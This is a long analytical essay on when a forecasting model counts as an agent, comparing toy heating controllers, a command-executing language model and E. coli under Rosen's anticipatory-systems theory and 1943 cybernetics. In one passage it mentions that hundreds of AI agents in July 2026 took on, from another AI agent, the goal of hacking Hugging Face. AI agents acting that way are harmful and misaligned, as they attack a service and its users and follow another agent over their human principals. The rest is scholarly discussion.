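# When a learned predictor becomes an agent acting on its own forecasts

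## What is being asked, and the systems used to test the answers

A forecasting model takes in observations and returns an estimate of something nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's temperature or the next word of a text. The engineer who installs the model can show the estimate on a screen or use it to control a heater, a robot arm or a computer's command line, without changing the model. People are tempted to talk about goals only when the estimate controls something. A heating system that runs on a temperature forecast looks as though it is trying to keep the house warm, while a screen showing the same forecast isn't trying to do anything.

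The wire only carries a number from one box to another, so it is not obvious what it could have added. The goal may belong to the whole arrangement and to none of its parts, or only to the person who did the wiring. Biologists, control engineers, decision theorists and AI researchers have all defined agency in ways that bear on this question, but their definitions conflict.

### Some vocabulary

A predictor is a system that maps observations to a forecast. An effector is any part through which a system changes itself or its surroundings, such as a heater or a muscle. According to *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026), cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control, described both organisms and machines as closed loops linking sensors, comparators and effectors. A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action, given what it has observed.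 A policy need not involve forecasting. For example, "heat if the room is below 18 degrees" is a complete policy.

A world model is an internal model of how the environment changes, including how it responds to actions. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) divides it into two parts: a rule for which states of the world produce which observations, and a rule for how the current state and the chosen action lead to the next state. A predictor can work without the part about actions. For example, a model fitted to ten winters of records from an unheated barn may forecast cooling very well and contain nothing about heaters.

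Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use "agent" in its ordinary sense, to mean something that observes its environment and acts in it in order to achieve goals. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "in order to", which Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues try to do in *The Scientist AI*. They split agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. On their account, a goal-directed system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained simply to match its data has no goal in this sense, but giving one class double weight in training introduces a preference. They write that a language model trained on human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text, though the software around it can easily make it so.

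### Why biologists and AI researchers both ask

Robert Rosen (1934–1998), an American theoretical biologist, wrote *Anticipatory Systems* in the first half of 1979 and published it in 1985 (second edition 2012). The book describes systems that contain predictive models and use the predictions to control their current behaviour. Rosen thought that much, perhaps most, of biological behaviour worked this way, down to the level of molecules.

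Rosen trained under Nicolas Rashevsky at the University of Chicago and took over his programme of relational biology, which set out to study how a living thing is organised apart from what it is made of. Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, a friendly but critical assessment, quotes Rashevsky's motto, "Throw away the physics, keep the organisation". In practice this meant treating the components of an organism as black boxes and studying only the relations between them. Siekmann gives the example of calcium signalling, in which many kinds of cell pass signals along by oscillations in their calcium level. The channels and pumps involved are much the same across cell types, yet the oscillations look very different, so an obvious explanation is that the parts interact differently.

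A system that displays a forecast on a screen and one that uses the forecast to control a heater also differ in organisation, since the same predictor is connected differently in each. If organisation is what counts, a criterion developed for organisms might also apply to machines, which is the main reason for using a biologist's theory to address a question about software.

AI safety researchers have a more practical interest. Some of them hope to build very capable predictors without goals and use them as a check on AI agents. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base such a plan on the distinction between a system that honestly predicts agents and the consequences of actions and an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. They acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the predictor and that someone could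 still build it into an agentic system. This might take little work, since Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe doing it by asking the predictor what one should do to achieve some goal and continuing to feed it the observations that follow each action. A developer who promises a predictor and not an agent needs to be able to say at what point in this process the predictor becomes an agent.

Levine thinks that calculators and compilers have no goals and that any goal belongs to the operator, but gives a case where this description fits badly. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and they got that goal from another AI agent rather than from a human.

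### One room

Real systems are too complicated for comparing definitions, so it helps to have something small enough to work out by hand. Take one room and let time run in hourly steps. The room loses 1 degree in an hour without heating and gains 1 degree in an hour with it. Write T for the temperature at the start of an hour, and u for the heater, with u = 1 for on and u = 0 for off. Then

T(next) = T − 1 + 2u

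The room starts at 20 degrees and should not fall below 18. The people who use the room set that limit, which is not part of the equation.

Five of the seven test systems live in this room:

1. The thermostat heats only once the room is below 18.
2. The screen forecast computes what the temperature will be in three hours without heating, and displays it. Nobody acts on it.
3. The forecast trigger computes the same number as the screen forecast, and heats now if that number is below 18.
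4. The planner forecasts the result of every heating schedule for the next three hours, throws out the schedules that let the room fall below 18, and takes the cheapest of the rest. If several cost the same, it takes the one that heats latest. It carries out the first hour and then plans again.
5. The copied controller is a small network that someone has trained to reproduce the planner's choices. It takes in a temperature and returns "on" or "off", and computes no forecast on the way.

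The first example is the thermostat, which turns the heater on only when the room is below 18. The room cools from 20 to 19 to 18. The heater stays off at 18, so the next reading is 17. The heater then comes on and the room returns to 18, but the heater goes off again and the room drops back to 17. The thermostat corrects every drop below 18, but only after it has happened.

The screen forecast first displays 17, the temperature the room will reach after cooling from 20 for three hours. Nobody touches the heater, so three hours later the room is at 17 and the forecast was right.

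The trigger starts from the same forecast of 17. Since 17 is below 18, it heats, and the room rises to 21. From 21 the forecast is 18, which is not below 18, so the heater goes off and the room returns to 20. The cycle then repeats, so at hour three the room is at 21, not 17. The forecast turned out false because the system acted on it. The forecast can also be read as a conditional ("17 if nobody heats"), which is still true, but it then describes a course of events that the trigger's rule prevents.

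The planner compares eight schedules, since the heater can be on or off in each of three hours. With no heating the room goes 19, 18, 17, which is unacceptable. One hour of heating is enough, whether it comes first (21, 20, 19), second (19, 20, 19) or third (19, 18, 19). All three schedules have the same cost, so the planner chooses the one that heats last. The room then goes 19, 18, 19, as forecast, and planning again each hour doesn't change this. The planner's forecast comes true, unlike the trigger's, because it already includes what the heater will do.

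| Temperature at hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Screen forecast (no heating) | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Forecast trigger | 20 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| Planner, and its copy | 20 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 18 |

Over six hours, the thermostat and the planner each heat the room for two hours, and the trigger heats it for three. The planner's only advantage over the thermostat is that it heats one hour sooner, which keeps the room from ever reaching 17.

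The trigger heats when T − 3 is below 18, which means when T is below 21. The planner heats at 18 and stays off at 19 and above, so for readings in whole degrees, it heats when T is below 19. An ordinary thermostat set to 21 would therefore match the trigger hour for hour, and one set to 19 would match the planner. As long as the room behaves as described, nobody could tell from the temperature record whether a system was forecasting.

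The copied controller is a concrete example of the same difficulty, because it may have learned only the rule "on below 19". Bengio and colleagues distinguish explicit planning, as in a chess program that searches through a tree of possible moves, from implicit planning, as in a chess network that proposes a move instantly. Under their distinction, the copy could be described as planning implicitly, but definitions of agency are likely to differ on whether it does so or has merely inherited a threshold.

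### A language model and a bacterium

The sixth system is a language model connected to a program that executes the commands it predicts. A basic language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It is trained to give higher probability, on average, to the words that come next in human writing. To have the model control the heater, a program could give it a log of a caretaker reading the thermometer and typing commands, ending with a reading of 18. The most likely next line is the command that turns the heater on, because that is what caretakers do in such logs. The program runs the command, adds the new reading to the log, and has the model predict another line.

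The model is still continuing a document, but the heater goes on and off at sensible times, and nobody had to write the number 18 into the program because the model can get it from the log. Fornasiere and colleagues explain such behaviour as imitation. In their account, humans are agents, so a system that reproduces the statistics of human language will often act like an agent, especially when the text sets up a goal.

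The seventh system is a bacterium that switches on genes before a regular change in its surroundings. The best-known example is *Escherichia coli*, which travels from the soil through an animal's mouth to the gut. The temperature rises first and the oxygen runs out later, so warmth is a reliable sign that oxygen will be low. Switching to a metabolism that works without oxygen is slow and takes a lot of resources, and a cell that mistimes the switch can die. *Biological Prescience* (Deans, 2021) reviews experiments in which researchers warmed the bacteria while oxygen was still plentiful. Genes for using oxygen became less active, while genes for living without it became more active. *E. coli* also prepares for changes in food. According to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*, it encounters the sugar lactose early in the gut and the sugar maltose about three hours later, and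 lactose already switches on the genes for digesting maltose.

These results establish a regulatory link from an early cue to a later need, but they do not by themselves establish that the cell contains a forecast. A sceptic could call the link a well-timed reflex, just as they could call the copied controller a thermostat with a well-chosen setting.

### What a usable criterion has to do

A criterion for agency should first distinguish among these seven systems. If it admits all of them, or none, it can't help anyone decide what to do about a particular machine. "Affects the future" is too broad, since even a rolling stone does that. A ranking would also be enough, provided that somebody can say what increases along it. Levine, for example, treats agency as a matter of degree, from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human being.

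The criterion should also be checkable by observation or experiment. The table of temperatures shows that watching a system in its usual conditions may not be enough, and that an investigator may have to look inside the system or interfere with it. Levine suggests changing the wiring. If someone rewires the thermostat so that it switches on a cooling unit, each drop in temperature triggers more cooling, and the room gets steadily colder.

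A smaller change separates the planner from its copy. If the room starts at 19 degrees and loses 2 degrees an hour, an hour of heating only holds the temperature steady. A planner that has received the new equation heats at once and keeps the room at 19. The copy still stays off at 19, and the room falls to 17. A planner using the old equation makes the same mistake as the copy, so the experiment detects forecasting only when someone or something keeps the planner's model up to date.

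In a comparable experiment on the bacterium, *E. coli* bred under repeated heat with constantly high oxygen lost the link between heat and the low-oxygen genes, according to *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*. This is decent evidence that the link depends on the regularity in the surroundings and is not an unavoidable side effect of heat. But the change came from evolution in a population, so it is little evidence of whether any single cell can revise anything.

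Finally, the answer should not depend on the observer's wishes. A company that wants its product to count as a tool and a critic who wants it to count as an agent should get the same result. This is hard to achieve because it is often useful to describe a machine as if it had beliefs and goals, and how useful that is varies from person to person. For example, a tenant might say the heating is trying to keep the place warm, while an electrician with the circuit diagram can explain what it does without mentioning a goal.

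Some choices remain, including whether the system is the predictor alone or the predictor with its wire and heater. The screen forecast and the trigger contain the same predictor, so a criterion based only on the predictor's internals can't distinguish them, but one based on the whole arrangement may well give different answers for each. This is acceptable if the boundary is stated explicitly and everyone who draws the same boundary gets the same answer.

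## Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system

Rosen (1985) defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a model predicting the system itself, its environment or both, and that can use this model to change its present state to suit what the model predicts for later. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, quotes the original wording and calls it clear. But the definition is loose enough that whether some of the seven test systems qualify depends on how one reads a single phrase.

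### What the wording requires

Rosen's definition requires a system "containing a predictive model", so the model must lie inside whatever boundary the investigator has drawn. A heater whose owner consults a newspaper forecast counts only if the owner is part of the system. Rosen wrote in the preface that the book deals with model-based behaviour however the model came about and whether or not it is accurate, so a system with a poor model still counts.

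The definition also doesn't require the system to build the model itself. Riegler (2004), in *Whose Anticipations?*, reads the definition as assuming that it does, and rejects that assumption. Riegler argues that all anticipatory systems rest on implicit ones, which make no explicit forecast but react at the right time because design or evolution made them that way. In the room, an engineer wrote the equation that the planner uses, and the definition's wording allows this.

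The model may cover the system, the environment or both. The trigger's model covers only the unheated room, but the planner's equation includes the heater, so the planner also predicts the effects of its own actions.

Finally, the system must "change state at an instant" in accord with predictions about a later instant. One of Rosen's 1978 papers opens by requiring only a subsystem that can serve as a predictive model of the world, and the screen forecast would meet that requirement. Later in the paper, Rosen is stricter, insisting in a passage Chrisley quotes that it is "the prediction, rather than the initial data, which is the actual stimulus" for the system's behaviour. But a screen literally changes state whenever its digits change, so excluding the screen forecast requires Rosen's account of how an anticipatory system is put together.

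### Models, and how a system uses one

Rosen defines a model as something that stands in a particular relation to a natural system, meaning some part of the world. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, illustrate the relation with a struck ball. Someone encodes the ball's initial state as numbers and uses Newtonian mechanics to infer that it will land 5 metres away after 0.72 seconds. Decoding turns these two numbers back into a place and a moment in the world. The mechanics is a model of the ball if the ball actually lands at that place and moment.

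Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, a 2026 paper that joins Rosen's theory to the work of the biologist Humberto Maturana, write this as an equation. Let B be the natural system, ε the encoding, T the change that B undergoes over some period, and T̃ the inference that stands for that change. Then

ε(T(B)) = T̃(ε(B))

On the left, one lets the world run and then encodes it, while on the right, one encodes it now and then infers the later state. For the unheated room, encoding means reading the thermometer. Reading it after three hours gives 17, and so does reading it now and subtracting 3. The cooling takes three hours, but the subtraction takes a tiny fraction of a second. This difference matters because a forecast that arrives with the event is useless. Soto-Astorga and Letelier call the model's own, faster time "surrogate time".

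Rosen's anticipatory system has a model that runs ahead of the object system it describes, and effectors that can change the object system or its inputs. Rosen divides the object system's states into desirable and undesirable regions. While the model's path stays in the desirable region, the effectors do nothing. When the path enters the undesirable region, the model activates the effectors, which change the object system's course. In a 1986 review of Rosen's book, Eric Minch distinguished this anticipatory control, which prevents a predicted deviation, from reactive control, which corrects an existing one.

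The forecast trigger follows this design almost exactly. Its object system is the room, its model is a subtraction, its effector is the heater, and its undesirable region is any temperature below 18 degrees. The planner follows the same design but runs the model eight times before it acts. The screen forecast has the model but no effector that reaches the room, so it does not meet Rosen's definition.

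Rosen was thinking about governments as well as organisms. *Anticipation and dynamics* (Nadin, 2010) describes a lecture of 16 May 1972, "Planning, management, policies and strategies", which Rosen prepared for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions. It opened by calling the mood of the time apocalyptic. Rosen's architecture depends on somebody having already decided which states are undesirable, which an audience like that would probably take for granted.

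### Why the future causes nothing

Rosen admitted that, strictly speaking, an "anticipatory" system is one whose present changes depend on future circumstances, and that scientists had refused to study such systems because they would violate causality. The internal model avoids this problem by letting the system respond to a forecast made in the present. The trigger reads the thermometer, computes its forecast and switches on the heater, all at hour zero.

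What settles the matter, I think most readers would agree, is that the room never reaches 17.

The forecast of 17, which already existed at hour zero, turned the heater on, since an event that never happens cannot cause anything. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, likewise holds that anticipatory systems do not violate causality. Judith Rosen, Robert Rosen's daughter, writes in a preface to the second edition of his book that for living things the future is as powerful a cause of current behaviour as the past. This can be right only as shorthand for the effect of predictions.

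Rosen's biological example is forward activation. In a chain of chemical reactions, one enzyme turns a starting substance into a second substance, another enzyme turns that into a third, and so on. In forward activation, the starting substance also speeds up an enzyme near the end of the chain. Suppose material takes ten minutes to reach that enzyme. A surge in the starting substance speeds up the enzyme at once, so it is already working fast enough to prevent a buildup when the surge arrives. The concentration at the start of the chain serves as a forecast of the concentration further down ten minutes later.

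If this counts as a predictive model, then a predictive model can be as simple as one concentration and one chemical link. It is then hard to see what would exclude a thermostat set to 19. In the unheated room, a reading of 18 now means a reading of 17 an hour later, and the thermostat uses that regularity just as the late enzyme uses the regularity in its pathway. Rosen's own example is therefore a borderline case between forecasting and reacting at a well-chosen moment.

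### Why models go out of date

Suppose a new reaction starts to drain material from the middle of the chain. The late enzyme still speeds up after every surge at the start, but this no longer does any good. Every part still works as before, but the early concentration no longer matches the later one. Rosen called this a global failure and thought every anticipatory system was vulnerable to it. As Soto-Astorga and Letelier explain the argument, a model is a closed system that stands for an open one, so it leaves out influences that may later matter. It therefore protects the system only for a finite period, which Rosen discussed as "temporal spanning". He went on to apply the idea to ageing.

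Judith Rosen gives the example of plants sold as "annuals" in western New York, many of which are really perennials from places without a hard winter. Native plants there start to go dormant in mid to late August, on cues such as day length, while the imported plants bloom until the first freeze kills them. Growers use the same dependence on cues to make lilies flower for Easter. She argues that plants must contain a model because they can be fooled in this way. This is weak evidence, because being fooled shows only that a system relies on a cue, and reactive systems also rely on cues. An ordinary thermostat, for example, can be fooled by holding a candle under it.

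Soto-Astorga and Letelier think that Rosen's account makes eventual failure inevitable, but they argue that an organism can avoid it. As long as the organism keeps its basic organisation, its regulatory network can go on changing until the model fits again, which an observer would call learning. They may overstate their contrast with Rosen, whose chapter on anticipatory systems has sections on adaptation and learning. The argument for drift also leaves open how soon a model will fail. For example, a model of a sealed laboratory chamber might well stay accurate for longer than the machine using it lasts.

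### Four conditions, and forecasts that have to come true

Soto-Astorga and Letelier restate Rosen's theory as four conditions on a system A that deals with another system B:

1. A contains a model of B that leaves some of B out. The model influences the part of A that deals with B, and that part doesn't influence the model.
2. The present state of A encodes, in the model, a later state of B.
3. A acts on B through effectors, using the model's predictions.
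4. The model preserves some relevant property of A, for example by keeping its organisation from falling apart.

The requirement to preserve something is not in the 1985 sentence. It is easy to apply to a cell, but whether a heating controller meets it depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Rosen's original diagram places the object system inside the anticipatory system. On that reading, the room is part of A, and the model preserves its warmth. If the boundary is drawn around the controller's box instead, a cold room does not harm the system, because the box works as well at 10 degrees as at 20.

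Rosen also compared the model with what later happens. Equation 6.21 of the book, the concordance condition, sets the state predicted for a time h ahead equal to the state that actually occurs then:

u_p(t + h) = u(t + h)

The screen forecast meets this condition, since it shows 17 and the room reaches 17, but the trigger does not. If the heater runs for k of the next three hours, the temperature at the end is T − 3 + 2k, while the trigger's forecast is always T − 3. The error is 2k degrees, so the forecast is correct only if the heater stays off throughout, and the trigger makes it wrong by turning the heater on. For the trigger's first forecast, k is 2, so the room reaches 21 instead of 17.

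If concordance decided what counts as an anticipatory system, it would include the screen that does nothing and exclude the trigger that works. Rosen didn't require a good model, so it makes more sense to treat concordance as a measure of how good the model is.

Soto-Astorga and Letelier make a more basic objection: the condition assumes a world that evolves independently of the organism. One of their counterexamples is atmospheric oxygen. They estimate that one lineage of bacteria began to split water and release oxygen about 3.2 billion years ago. The gas was poisonous to its competitors, but it became a permanent part of the atmosphere, and later lineages came to depend on it. Organisms help make the environment they have to cope with, so an accurate model would have to include their effects on it.

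They therefore replace concordance with a loop:

s(t + h) = σ(μ(π(s(t)), m(t)))

Here s is the signal inside the organism, π picks an action in response to it, μ gives the effect of that action on the surroundings m, and σ turns the result into a new signal. The loop is meant to reach a fixed point, in which the model selects actions that produce a world consistent with the model, while the organism keeps its organisation.

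This repairs concordance. For example, the planner's forecast of 19 degrees at hour three comes true partly because the planner heats during the third hour. Chrisley had already made the underlying point that if a system's outputs affect its later inputs, it has to anticipate its outputs to anticipate its inputs.

Including the heater's effect in the trigger's forecast would not be enough. Suppose the trigger can heat for one hour out of the three, and does so only if its forecast is below 18. If the forecast is below 18, it heats and the room ends at 19. If the forecast is 18 or above, it doesn't heat and the room ends at 17. No forecast can therefore be correct. The planner avoids this problem because it evaluates each forecast together with the schedule that would produce it.

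The planner has the opposite problem because it has too many consistent forecasts. Each of its eight schedules produces the forecast result if the planner carries it out, even the one with no heating, for which it correctly forecasts 17, so consistency gives no reason to choose one over another. Only the separate requirement that the temperature stay at 18 or above rules out the unheated schedule. This corresponds to the requirement that an organism keep its organisation. Soto-Astorga and Letelier say that the existence, uniqueness and stability of their fixed points are open mathematical questions, and they offer living organisms as proof that some exist.

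They also say that an organism has achieved the right coupling when the loop has stable recurrent patterns, which is a much weaker condition than agreement with a model. Both the trigger and the thermostat settle into such patterns. The trigger alternates between 20 and 21 while making a false forecast every hour, and the thermostat alternates between 17 and 18 without making any forecast.

### Finding the forecast inside the system

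Chrisley starts from a common formal version of Rosen's definition, in which the next state of a system depends on its present state and on the state it anticipates:

S(t + 1) = F(S(t), S*(t + 1))

S* is the anticipated state. Chrisley adds two things the equation leaves out. An anticipation has two dates, the date it is made and the date it is about, because one can anticipate 25 December on the 23rd and again, differently, on the 24th. A real system also receives inputs from outside.

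Chrisley also requires the equation to describe causes, which matters more for the test systems. A system doesn't qualify just because someone could describe it this way. A thermostat set to 21 switches the heater exactly as the trigger does, so someone could describe the thermostat as acting on a forecast. But the trigger stores its forecast as a number that an investigator can change, and the thermostat has no such number. If the investigator overwrites the trigger's 17 with 25, the heater stays off although the room is at 20.

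This gives the criterion a practical test, but with an awkward consequence. If a programmer simplified the trigger's code from "T − 3 < 18" to "T < 21", the heater would behave exactly as before, but the system would no longer be anticipatory. The simplified code merges a fact about the room (it loses 3 degrees in three hours) with a limit that people have chosen (18 degrees). Someone who learns that the room now cools faster would have to work out a new threshold from both, whereas in the original code they could correct the fact and leave the limit alone. This difference is real, but it is a small basis for distinguishing anticipatory systems from others.

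Chrisley also questions whether an anticipation is really about the future. Suppose an animal's nervous system enters a certain state shortly before a predator attacks. The state could mean "a predator will be here in thirty seconds", but it could also mean "a predator is now thirty seconds away", which describes the present. Perhaps one can reinterpret every supposed anticipation this way. For example, the trigger's "17 degrees in three hours" would become "the room is now three hours of cooling away from 17".

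The choice between the two readings matters if the system later checks its forecasts, although Chrisley allows that it may make no difference. If the predator turns aside after ten seconds, the statement about the future was false, but the statement about the distance may still have been true when the animal entered the state. A system that revises its model after such a miss treats the state as a claim about the later moment. As described, none of the systems in the room does this, so the two readings are equally good for them.

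### Anticipation without a model

Some researchers don't require a model for anticipation. Daniel Dubois, who works on the mathematics of anticipation, calls it weak when a system uses a model to predict the future, and strong when the anticipation arises from the system itself. Stepp and Turvey explain the difference with a baseball player running to catch a fly ball. The player could use the laws of mechanics to predict where the ball will land and run there. The player could also watch the ball's image rise and run so that it keeps rising at a constant speed. If the image slows down, the ball will fall short and the player should run forward. If it speeds up, the ball will go overhead. A player who keeps the speed constant reaches the right place at the right time without predicting where or when the ball will come down.

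Their other example is a pair of lasers. The transmitter receives its own light back after a delay τ, and the receiver gets the transmitter's light with almost no delay. Writing x for the state of the transmitter and y for that of the receiver, they give

dx/dt = −a·x(t) − b·sin x(t − τ)

dy/dt = −a·y(t) − b·sin x(t)

These equations show why the receiver runs ahead. If the transmitter's equation is written for a moment τ later, its last term becomes b·sin x(t), the same as in the receiver's equation. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels that term, so the gap D between the receiver now and the transmitter τ later obeys dD/dt = −a·D. For positive a, this gap shrinks toward zero, and the receiver ends up doing now what the transmitter will do after the delay. Stepp and Turvey reproduce measurements from real lasers in which the receiver's intensity leads the transmitter's. This can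 happen without anything travelling back from the future because the transmitter's present light helps determine its own later state, and the receiver gets that light sooner.

The lasers may also use a model, since the receiver has the same a and b as the transmitter and could be described as a working copy of it without the delay. Researchers also disagree about how to classify Rosen's theory. Stepp and Turvey classify it as weak anticipation, along with the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea of a small-scale mental model of reality. Chrisley uses "weak" for systems in which the anticipation is a cause. Soto-Astorga and Letelier classify living anticipatory systems as strong, because a cell's regulatory network is part of its metabolism and can't be detached as a separate predictor.

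Strong anticipation is too broad a concept for classifying machines. If anticipation requires only a lawful regularity and a well-placed response, then the thermostat set to 19 and the copied controller arguably both anticipate.

### What the bacteria add

The experiments on *Escherichia coli* are the best evidence that very simple organisms prepare for events that haven't happened yet. Nadin summarises 2009 work by Mitchell and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science, who found that microorganisms' genetic networks can begin to respond to the next event in a sequence before it starts. The early response to lactose disappeared in bacteria that no longer met maltose afterwards, and the response to heat disappeared in bacteria bred with plenty of oxygen. Because this happened with two unrelated pairs of cues, the early response is much less likely to be a side effect.

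Chrisley considers a theory of representation under which the lactose response would be a genuine anticipation. On this theory, a state represents whatever condition it correlated with in the organism's ancestors, if that correlation explains why the state survived. The condition can be in the future, so if ancestral cells did better because maltose followed lactose, the signal that lactose triggers represents maltose.

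It is harder to say whether a single cell contains a model. Soto-Astorga and Letelier identify the model with the cell's regulatory and signalling network, and they argue that it is predictive because it runs faster than its surroundings. Signals inside a cell take milliseconds to seconds and gene regulation takes minutes, while the relevant changes outside take minutes to hours or longer. Speed lets a system respond in time, but it doesn't show that the response came from a forecast. A thermostat's switch is also much faster than a cooling room. They also require the network to select which sequence of steps begins. This excludes a falling rock but not a thermostat, which selects between on and off. The link from lactose to maltose has the same structure as forward activation, Rosen's own example, so the bacterium is anticipatory by the standard of that example. It is a doubtful case under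 any standard that requires a separate forecast.

### The seven systems

| System | Contains a forecast | Forecast drives an effector | Forecast comes true | Anticipatory by the 1985 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | – | No |
| Screen forecast | Yes | No | Yes | Only if changing a display counts |
| Forecast trigger | Yes | Yes | Not when it heats | Yes |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
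| Copied controller | None computed | No | – | No |
| Language model with commands | Yes, of text | Yes | Yes, of text | Yes, read literally |
| Bacterium | Disputed | Yes, if the cue counts as one | Usually, in the gut | Yes, by Rosen's example |

Rosen defines anticipation by what is inside the system, so his definition classifies the planner and its copy differently even though they heat the room identically. This distinction matters for predicting what the system will do after the room changes, though anyone who cares only about the room's temperature will find it pointless.

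The language model is the oddest case. It forecasts the next line of a caretaker's log, and when that line is a command, the program carries it out and adds it to the log, which makes the forecast come true. This reverses Rosen's architecture, in which the effectors act to prevent what the model predicts. The language model also predicts the log, not the room, so the system may turn the heater on without any part of it having forecast a temperature. An investigator could look for such a forecast inside the network and try overwriting it, as with the trigger. Soto-Astorga and Letelier class language models as merely reactive, but their grounds would exclude every computer program, including the planner.

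### Who decides what is undesirable

Rosen's definition doesn't mention desirable and undesirable regions, and his architecture uses them without explaining where they come from. Suppose someone reverses the planner's limit, so that the planner rejects every schedule that leaves the room at 18 or above after three hours. The planner would leave the heater off and let the room get colder. Its equation would be the same, its forecasts just as accurate, and it would be just as anticipatory. An investigator can therefore use the definition to establish that a system acts on forecasts, but not what the system is trying to achieve.

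Rosen wrote that an anticipatory system's models make up its individuality, and that changing the models changes its identity. By that measure, the ordinary planner and the reversed one are the same individual, since they share a model. This seems wrong unless the limit counts as part of the model, in which case the model contains something that isn't a prediction.

Soto-Astorga and Letelier give a better answer for organisms. They hold that an error presupposes a norm inside the system, and that a living thing's norm is the survival of its own organisation. The undesirable region is then wherever that organisation breaks down, so no observer has to define it. For example, a bacterium that switches its metabolism at the wrong time can die, regardless of how an observer judges the switch.

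The planner has no comparable limit of its own. At 17 degrees the people in the room are uncomfortable but the planner is unharmed, so the limit is theirs. The language model's limit comes from a caretaker's log, and anyone who edits the log can change the limit.

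## Control theory: purpose as error correction, and models inside controllers

Four decades before Rosen's book, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) held in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that a machine can have a purpose if it corrects its own errors, whether or not it forecasts. This is a little surprising because, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

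### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe an object by its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and its input (outside events that change it), and leave its internal structure to a different kind of study. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then divide it into successively narrower classes.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone and a soaring bird are both passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its movement isn't directed towards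 any final condition, even though somebody built it for a purpose.

Some purposeful behaviour uses feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the object while it acts. A frog's strike at a fly does not, because it is too fast for the frog to adjust once it has started. Feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

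The thermostat meets the test for purpose. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the target of 18 degrees, and acts to reduce the difference. Its behavior is therefore purposeful and uses feedback, but it isn't predictive. On this account, a system can have a goal without containing a forecast, but the lack of a forecast excludes the thermostat from Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system.

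The 1943 scheme classifies the other test systems less well. It ignores internal structure, so it has to put the planner and its copy in the same class because they produce the same output from the same input. It has no proper class for *E. coli*. The bacterium responds to warmth before the oxygen runs out, so no signal from the later loss of oxygen corrects the early response. This is prediction without feedback, and the scheme includes prediction only as a subdivision of feedback. Rosen's forward activation, in which the start of a chemical pathway speeds up an enzyme near its end, has no proper class for the same reason.

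### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the scheme seven years later in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). In a footnote, he points out that a perfectly still object with other things moving around it "behaves" under the 1943 definition, since it changes relative to its surroundings. The definition of a goal is just as broad. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, recounts two of the counterexamples. A roulette wheel with a weight added to it would have a purpose of its own, because it comes to rest at a definite place. So would a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, because it has reached a final condition that correlates with an event.

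The same point applies to the screen forecast. Its digits have a definite correlation with an event, the temperature three hours later, so an observer could interpret the screen as aiming at that correlation. Taylor also suggested that it is difficult to identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. To the extent that this is right, the purpose lies in the observer's description.

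Rosenblueth and colleagues recognized that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague. They kept the concept of purpose because they took the purpose of a voluntary act to be a physiological fact. A person who decides to drink a glass of water selects that result, not the muscles to contract or their order. This is a fair argument about people, but we can't use it to tell which machines resemble people in this respect.

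Two of the three, Rosenblueth and Wiener, replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he seems to object emphatically to nearly everything in their paper. According to Nahas, they insisted that purpose should be recognisable from the act, without studying the structure of the thing that acts, and they allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, giving the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel as examples. They therefore accepted the counterexample. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl would presumably also count as purposeful, in which case the word excludes little.

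Taylor's objection is strong against goals defined as final conditions but weaker against feedback, because an experimenter can test for feedback without opening the device. If the experimenter cools the thermostat's sensor with an ice cube, the heater comes on. If the experimenter moves the broken clock's hands, they stay in their new position. These results don't depend on how anyone describes the two objects.

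The experiment doesn't settle which effect of the feedback is the goal. A thermostat set to 18 holds the room between 17 and 18, and it also burns gas every other hour. We identify "keep the room at 18" as the goal by looking at the dial, which a person set. Nahas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas on the same difficulty. Jonas objects that the cybernetic account confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out.

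### Why controllers acquire models

Feedback alone can work badly. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that overshoots a moving light, receives a stronger correction, overshoots further the other way, and finally misses. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to carry a glass of water to the mouth. The patient's hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

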